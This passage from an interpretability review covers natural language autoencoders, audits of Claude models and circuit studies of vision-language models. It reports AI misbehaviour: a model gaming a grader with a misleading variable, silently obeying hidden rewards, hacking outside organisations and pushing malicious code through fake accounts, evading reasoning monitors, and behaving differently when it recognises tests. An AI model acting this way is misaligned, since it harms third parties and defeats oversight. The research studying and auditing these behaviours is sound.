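*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the guesses used in the preparatory stage were bad. NLAs coped fairly well with irrelevant statements. But an NLA that started from entirely implausible guesses reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. A reconstructor can evidently learn to use false statements as long as they vary with the activation in a regular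 way. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is right, as it is with sparse autoencoders.

### What the explanations revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Early versions of the model sometimes unexpectedly answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

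The researchers examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all of them, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. They later found such examples.

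This audit detected a state and also produced a likely explanation of why it arose. Because the hypothesis came before the search, the discovery is better evidence than a flaw noticed by chance while browsing the data. The case would be much stronger if retraining the model without those examples made the switches disappear.

In another transcript, the researchers had rigged a code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately and told that the user could not see the tool's output. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and used its own result instead of the tool's.

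An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and they outweighed a feature for 92 on the tool's output. The NLA explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The graph is good evidence of where the number came from, but it cannot confirm this interpretation of the model's intentions.

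Researchers can also use NLAs to intervene on a model by editing an explanation, reconstructing an activation from both the original and edited versions, and adding the difference to the model's activations. They tested this on Opus 4.6 with a couplet about a rabbit that earlier researchers had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse". The model then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of its lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme.

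A different edit gives better evidence because the new word in the explanation is not the word the model has to produce. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanation at one token so that it described a penalty instead of a reward. The resulting change increased the share of odd answers more effectively than a random vector did. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

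The most serious finding came from a training transcript of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The task prohibited macros, which are shorthand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True". Its written output contained no reasoning about a grader, but the NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead one. The number experiment showed that a Claude model can silently respond to a reward, which makes this explanation more believable but does not establish that Mythos Preview meant to deceive anyone.

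### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has read, so auditors can't take them literally. For a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Most false claims were related to the subject, and the explanations were more accurate about broad themes than about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as training improved the reconstructions.

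Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two partial ways to tell true claims from false ones. True claims were more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

Auditors can check a supposed quotation against the original text, but they have no such check for a claim that the model suspects a trap. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may draw conclusions that the model under study did not. For example, an activation might represent only an affair, a shutdown and a chance to use blackmail. A verbaliser that has learned about AI safety tests could add that the scenario looks like a test.

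### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail an engineer and never suggested in its reasoning that the scenario was artificial. But the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model believed this at the time, the refusal is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real office.

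Researchers cannot directly observe a model's belief that it is being evaluated, but they can change conditions that should strengthen or weaken it and check whether the NLA measurements change accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grading model found it in the explanation of at least one token. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model 97 percent of the time.

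They first compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, or 4 percent. Its flag rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was in a test. The two flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so an NLA may not distinguish between a model thinking about tests and a model believing it is in one.

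They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run an experiment and wanted help with the result. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In a further experiment, the researchers steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the measurements moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they built the steering vectors from prompts that told the model it was being tested, and added them at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The result shows that the NLA can detect an inserted signal, but a naturally occurring belief may be harder to read.

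The percentages have no absolute meaning either. With 50 explanations per transcript, even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would flag about 5 percent of transcripts if the errors were independent. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model had openly stated, because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare conditions.

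Reading every token with an NLA would take a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 5 million tokens of explanation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage of NLA training alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The Jacobian lens needs much less compute because it applies one linear map per layer. Anthropic has since developed a version, the J++ lens, that finds intermediate steps more reliably. But the Jacobian lens produces lists of words, which are less expressive than sentences.

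### An audit with a known answer

To test whether NLAs help auditors reach the right conclusion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that had been deliberately given a hidden behaviour. It was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, like the model in the attribution-graph research that favoured chocolate in recipes. It was trained on invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, then trained further to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

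An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor. To succeed, it had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented flaws in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA explanations describing the habit as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits but none for the idea connecting them.

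When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they found the answer easily and the NLA added nothing. NLAs did help when agents could search all the training data, because those agents mostly looked in the wrong part of it. An NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

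Two features of the experiment make the results harder to interpret as evidence about activations. The researchers built the NLA from the altered model, so the verbaliser had also learned about the invented study and could have supplied the connection itself. That connection would still help an auditor, but it would not show that the model was using the idea when it wrote the recipe. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. They had good reason to do this and checked the new rubric against their own judgements, but the change favours tools like the NLA.

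### Investigating real cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

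Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Internal evidence can help explain a case that a simpler search has found, but it is not yet a practical way to find cases among millions of transcripts, because no one could run an NLA on that much text.

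The main question is whether the models believed the instructions and treated real computers as simulated ones, or saw signs that the targets were real and reasoned their way back to the conclusion that let them continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the September assessment contradicts the company's July explanation, and the model's own reasoning had persuaded a monitor.

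The written reasoning is weak evidence here because a sentence such as "this must be a simulation" fits both explanations. Activations that represented the target as real while the model wrote the opposite would be evidence for motivated reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" and which parts of the context drove its decisions, and cites these incidents as examples of the team's recent work. Even a clear reading of the model's state would not show which part of training had made it willing to continue.

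In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network, so a configuration mistake cannot explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

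Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of evaluations. Drawing on the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, researchers could repeat the exercise offline while suppressing evaluation awareness in the newer models, with suppression of unrelated directions as a control. If misconduct returned only when they suppressed awareness, that would count against better training as the explanation. If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret because the suppression might have been incomplete.

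Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the first three incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR will have access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

### Evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra

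Auditors have the same difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Transformer reports that Astra wrote about being evaluated much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the same report, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of Astra less informative. Astra also puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so it may recognise tests more often than its written reasoning shows.

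OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitors of its written reasoning, largely in tests that told it to do so. Across OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But a model that recognises evaluations may behave better in them than in ordinary use, so this comparison has the same weakness as the first results for Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond written reasoning.

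### Why two research teams changed their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from reverse-engineering whole models. Nanda and colleagues now measure their progress with proxy tasks, which are practical tests that stand in for the real goal. They try prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought before developing anything more complicated.

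Nanda's team pivoted to pragmatic interpretability partly because of its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Another reason was the audit of Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda discussed in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In that audit, simple steering helped rescue a safety evaluation even though no one had explained how the model recognises a test. Nanda went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking.

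Anthropic's team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey explains that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misconduct that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another is that a growing number of incidents need investigation.

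*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the practical approach because interpretability methods must compete with methods that avoid the extra work of examining the model's internals. It argues that researchers will then keep whatever improves a score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The post uses NLAs as an example, since nobody can trace an explanation to a particular part of the activation, and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal.

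The audits of Opus 4.6 partly bear this out. For the rigged tool, the researchers relied on an attribution graph, a product of the older programme, to check what the NLA suggested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, even when mechanistic methods can detect it. But they could confirm the cause of the language switching by inspecting training data, without a full account of the computation, so a partial explanation can be enough when it leads to something people can check.

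A reader who replied to Nanda defended basic research more broadly, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible, and might have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Neither team has given up such research entirely. Lindsey's plans include basic science on how models think and generalise, and Nanda recommends some curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to validate it. The disagreement remains over the proxy task, because a new theory may not improve results on any existing test until long after the time limit.

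## Vision-language models

Almost all the evidence so far concerns text, but today's leading models also answer questions about photographs, charts and screenshots. A causal explanation of these vision-language models, which accept both images and text, has to cover an extra stage that converts pixels into a form the language layers can use.

### How an image enters the model

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes the design of Gemma 3 4B, which is typical. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. Pooling reduces these vectors to 256, which are then converted to the format the language model uses for words. The resulting 256 image tokens join the text tokens in one sequence and pass through the same 34 layers. Researchers can therefore read and overwrite the residual stream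 at an image token just as they can at a text token.

Other models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, keep the image out of the text sequence. Instead, 8 of Llama 3.2 Vision's 40 layers receive visual information through cross-attention.

Causal tests are harder with images than with text because small, isolated edits are rarely possible. A researcher can replace "Colosseum" with "Louvre" and leave the rest of a sentence unchanged, but recolouring a strawberry changes many patches. The encoder also mixes information between patches, so overwriting the tokens that cover the strawberry may leave traces of its colour in other tokens.

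Some researchers add random noise to every image token. This removes all the visual information at once and may put the model in a state that no ordinary picture would produce. Others keep the picture and change the question, but then a component that responds to the question's wording can look as if it processes the image.

### When the picture contradicts what the model learned

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, examined LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma 3 12B. It paired pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with the start of a sentence. Both models completed "The wolf is howling at the" with "moon" when given only the text, but favored "sun" when also given the picture. Across more than 430 examples per model, the picture reduced the share of memory-based answers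 to 27 percent in LLaVA and 24 percent in Gemma, though the paper elsewhere gives Gemma's baseline as 18 percent.

The researchers applied the logit lens to each attention head's output at the last token to find where the two answers compete. They selected the 20 heads that most favoured the picture's answer and the 20 that most favoured the remembered one. The first group placed about 60 percent of its attention on the image, and the second placed 28 percent.

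They then changed the attention weights in both groups:

image attention of picture-favouring heads → (1 − λ) × original

text attention of memory-favouring heads → (1 + λ) × original

Positive values of λ should make the model favour memory over the picture, and negative values should do the opposite. In LLaVA, the share of memory-based answers rose to 74 percent in one direction and fell to 16 percent in the other. In Gemma, it rose as high as 83 percent. The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect. However, attention weights normally add up to 1, and the intervention breaks this rule. With λ at 0.5, a head with 72 percent of its attention on text would end up with 108 percent on text.

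Ortu and colleagues tested whether suppressing image attention in the picture-favouring heads simply stopped the models from seeing the image. The models still answered ordinary questions about which objects were present as accurately as before, although removing the image altogether reduced accuracy to chance. In LLaVA, blanking the patches that these heads attended to most raised the share of memory-based answers to about 80 percent, while blanking random patches made little difference. These controls are good evidence that the selected heads carry the picture's influence when it conflicts with memory, but they do not explain how the model recognises the sun.

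In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to five models with 3 billion to 10 billion parameters. They asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour a strawberry usually is. The models often gave the colour in the image for the second question too, and answered that question correctly only 18 to 56 percent of the time.

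Using examples where a model answered both questions correctly, the researchers patched activations between the two runs to find heads that affected the choice. They then set the outputs of these heads to zero at the last token:

| Model | Memory-based answers changed | Picture-based answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4 percent | 2.4 percent |
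| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0 percent | 7.5 percent |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 percent | 0.8 percent |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 percent | 1.7 percent |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the picture by default and need a few particular heads to answer from memory. These heads are clearly necessary for the memory-based answers, but the claim about a default is less certain. Many redundant heads may carry information about the visible colour, in which case removing a few would have little effect.

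The heads might also respond to the word "usually" instead of selecting between two sources of information. When the researchers varied the picture and kept the question fixed, ablating the heads they found changed between 1.8 and 40.6 percent of picture-based answers, so the asymmetry is weaker by that test. They suggest pairing each kind of question with each kind of picture to separate the effect of the wording from that of the conflict.

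A second test used 17 to 33 examples per model in which the picture conflicted with the model's memory, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Repeating the search recovered most of the same heads. Ablating the heads found this time changed 38 to 59 percent of memory-based answers and 4 to 14 percent of picture-based ones. The mechanism is therefore not limited to colours, although the difference between these two rates was not statistically significant in LLaVA.

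### The same task in text and in images

Models are often better at counting words in a list than objects in a picture. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. They wrote text and image versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, locating coloured objects, recalling facts and judging sentiment. For each version, they used gradients to estimate which heads and neurons mattered, then chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness score above 0.8.

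They divided each circuit into the parts that process the data, the question and the final answer. To compare text and image circuits, they divided the number of components in both by the number in either, then corrected for chance:

corrected overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

If two circuits overlap by 24 percent and random circuits of the same sizes overlap by 5 percent, the overlap corrected for chance is (24 − 5)/(100 − 5), or 20 percent. The corrected overlap averaged close to zero for the data, 12 percent for the question and 38 percent for the answer.

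Circuits with little overlap can still use the same mechanism, as the interchangeable circuits in Pythia had already shown. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the text and image circuits. Swapping the parts that handle the question and the answer reduced faithfulness only slightly, but swapping the parts that process the data did as badly as using random components. The models seem to read text and images differently but handle the rest of the task in much the same way.

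The researchers also found that image tokens come to resemble the matching text only in later layers, after the model has already moved much of their information to other positions. When they copied the later activations of the image tokens back into earlier layers, accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about a third of the gap with text. They chose the best of many pairs of layers, so selection may account for some of the gain. But the same procedure helped less on the text version in about 79 percent of cases, which supports their explanation that the visual information becomes usable too late.

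### Attribution graphs and dictionaries for images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* trains a transcoder for each layer of Gemma 3 4B and builds attribution graphs that begin with image tokens. In one test, the model received a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". Suppressing the visual features for Mars and activating features for Earth from another graph changed later features and the final output to match Earth.

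This resembles the swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku but is weaker evidence. The researchers ran their interventions on a model in which transcoders had replaced the MLPs, so the results show how that replacement model behaves. They also judged the changes by inspection and did not report a success rate.

The graphs suggested an explanation for a familiar error, in which a model shown a hand with six fingers counts five. Features for hands strongly activate features for the number five, which overwhelm the evidence for six. The researchers add that the encoder may over-emphasise the general concept of a hand, so the language layers may cause only part of the error.

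Labelling the features is harder for images than for text because an image token has no readable meaning of its own. The researchers used maps of the encoder's attention, which sometimes missed the relevant region. Computing one graph took 20 minutes on an H100 processor, but finding what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took 20 hours.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the same model. They used each method to choose the image patches that mattered most for a word in a caption, then removed those patches. Removing the patches chosen with transcoders had a larger and more consistent effect on the word's probability. This is useful evidence about which parts of the image matter, but because the test changes the input, it doesn't test the proposed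 path between features.

As a control, the researchers paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with irrelevant photographs. Removing the selected patches had almost no effect. This is reassuring, but the control is easy to pass, since removing any patches should leave the answer to such a question unchanged.

They also tried to predict hallucinations from the shape of the graphs, using 150 answers. Their classifier scored 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This modest correlation does not show that the differences in the graphs cause hallucinations.

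Other researchers steer visual features directly. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a model an empty image, activated one sparse-autoencoder feature in its vision encoder, and asked the model what it saw. The answer labels the feature by its effect, although the feature may play a smaller role when the model sees a real photograph. *Dr. No* (2026) describes steering features associated with declining to answer, so that a model refuses questions that can't be answered from the picture. This makes the features useful for controlling the model, but it doesn't explain how the model normally detects such questions.

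### Object hallucination

A vision-language model hallucinates an object when it describes something that is not in the picture. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked yes-or-no questions about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time.

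The researchers grouped components with a larger effect when the model answered correctly into a "grounding pathway" and those with a larger effect when it hallucinated into a "hallucination pathway". Scaling down the hallucination pathway, usually to a quarter or half of its normal output, reduced hallucinations by 40 to 76 percent on held-out questions and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. In LLaVA, the researchers had to limit the change to the ten strongest components because suppressing all 30 lowered accuracy by 9 points. Scaling down random components did not reduce hallucinations, and disabling the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance.

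The result therefore depends on which components the researchers change. The intervention also reduced false claims about relations between objects by 36 to 47 percent in three models. Only two models improved much on false claims about attributes, so different kinds of hallucination probably have partly different causes.

Liu and colleagues also report that grounding components switch from supporting the right answer to supporting the wrong one when a model hallucinates. Much of this switch may result from the method, because restoring a component tends to bring back the model's original answer, which is wrong in those cases. The suppression experiment is better evidence of what causes the errors.

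Reducing hallucinations can also make a model too cautious. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) intervened on 32 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 37 to 23 percent, but the share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 78 to 70 percent.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that real and invented objects often receive equal attention, so too little attention to the image is unlikely to explain all hallucinations. Masking the most-attended regions removes some hallucinations, but in other cases attention moves elsewhere and the model still names the object, as if it had learned to attend to some region before naming anything.

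Misleading text can also cause hallucinations. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines prompts that ask a model to describe, for example, four waterlilies when the picture shows three. Ablating a few attention heads reduced such errors by at least 40 percent in three models, but the heads copied the prompt differently in each model. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) uses path patching to identify heads that drive such errors and others that resist them.

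### Written reasoning about images

A model that writes out its reasoning can look back at the picture and correct itself. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested whether ten open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters do this. They inserted a false sentence about the picture at the start of each model's reasoning and let the model continue. Kimi-VL-A3B, for instance, read the colour of a cap correctly but answered "red" after the inserted sentence.

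On photographs they had described correctly without help, the models recovered from the false sentence only 50 percent of the time on average. With a neutral sentence in the same place, 94 percent of their answers were correct. Even when a model's confidence in its original answer had been above 99 percent, it recovered only 47.5 percent of the time. When a written description replaced the picture, recovery rose to 86 percent, although Qwen3.6-35B recovered slightly less often with text.

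Recovery was more common on charts (69 percent) and on mathematics problems shown as images (78 percent). Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false number clashes with the other evidence, whereas a wrong colour is as plausible as the right one. This fits the earlier finding that a model can easily detect an altered sum but not an altered name. The inserted sentence shows that the written reasoning clearly affects the answer here, but that reasoning can override what the model would otherwise have read from the image.

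Models that adopted the false claim still attended to the relevant object. Steering their attention during generation did not help, and prompting them to check made them reject true statements as well. Training on examples of recovery helped, even when the false sentence had a new form.

Some newer models can crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced each crop with one from a random part of the same picture. These are results from a test of fine visual detail:

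| Model | Accuracy with real crops | Accuracy with random crops | Altered runs that reached the crop limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 percent | 83.8 percent | 0 percent |
| Thyme | 83.2 percent | 82.2 percent | 0 percent |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 percent | 30.4 percent | 59.2 percent |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 percent | 23.6 percent | 84.8 percent |

DeepEyes and Thyme evidently gain little from what the crops show. Accuracy fell sharply for the other two models partly because they often detect that a crop is wrong and repeatedly request another until they run out of attempts. Their accuracy stayed well below normal even when they were forced to answer.

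To isolate a single crop, the researchers measured how far the right answer's probability exceeded that of the best wrong answer. They calculated

visual evidence gain = gap after the real crop − gap after a random crop

In DeepEyes, the gap grew by 0.412 after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one. The content of the crop therefore added only about 0.05, and the rest came from asking for a crop or from receiving any crop. In Qwen3-VL-8B, more than half of the crops had almost no effect, but the model was often already confident. When it wasn't confident, the average gain was 0.55. A crop can have no effect either because the model ignored it or because the model didn't need it.

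*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports a similar weakness in DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, where changing the visual parts of the reasoning had little effect on whether the answer was right. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) adapts hint tests to vision-language models. Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned biasing cues significantly more often than other models did.

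### What is known about production models

There is little published evidence about how Claude processes images. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists "small updates on visual features" for October 2025, but the entry does not make clear whether researchers changed the features or only observed them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a Jacobian-lens readout in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises an image of a face, but this is only an observation, without a test like the spider swap.

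Outsiders can still change the images a closed model receives. *See2Think* (2026) describes experiments that corrupted the intermediate images in the reasoning of GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open Qwen3-VL-32B. Even images that offered little direct benefit could strongly affect a model's decisions when corrupted. This is causal evidence about the inputs to the reasoning, but it leaves the internal steps unknown.

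Evidence on sound is also limited. *C³PO* (2026) measures how models that accept audio and images divide their attention among the inputs, and which words researchers can decode from the corresponding activations. Neither measurement tests whether the model uses that information.

The largest model in the circuit studies above has 14 billion parameters. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and all are far less capable than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Nine searches of the preprint server arXiv found no full causal account of how a frontier model gets from an image to an answer. The searches did not cover company blogs or news, and none specifically targeted audio or video, so they may have missed unpublished or less visible work.
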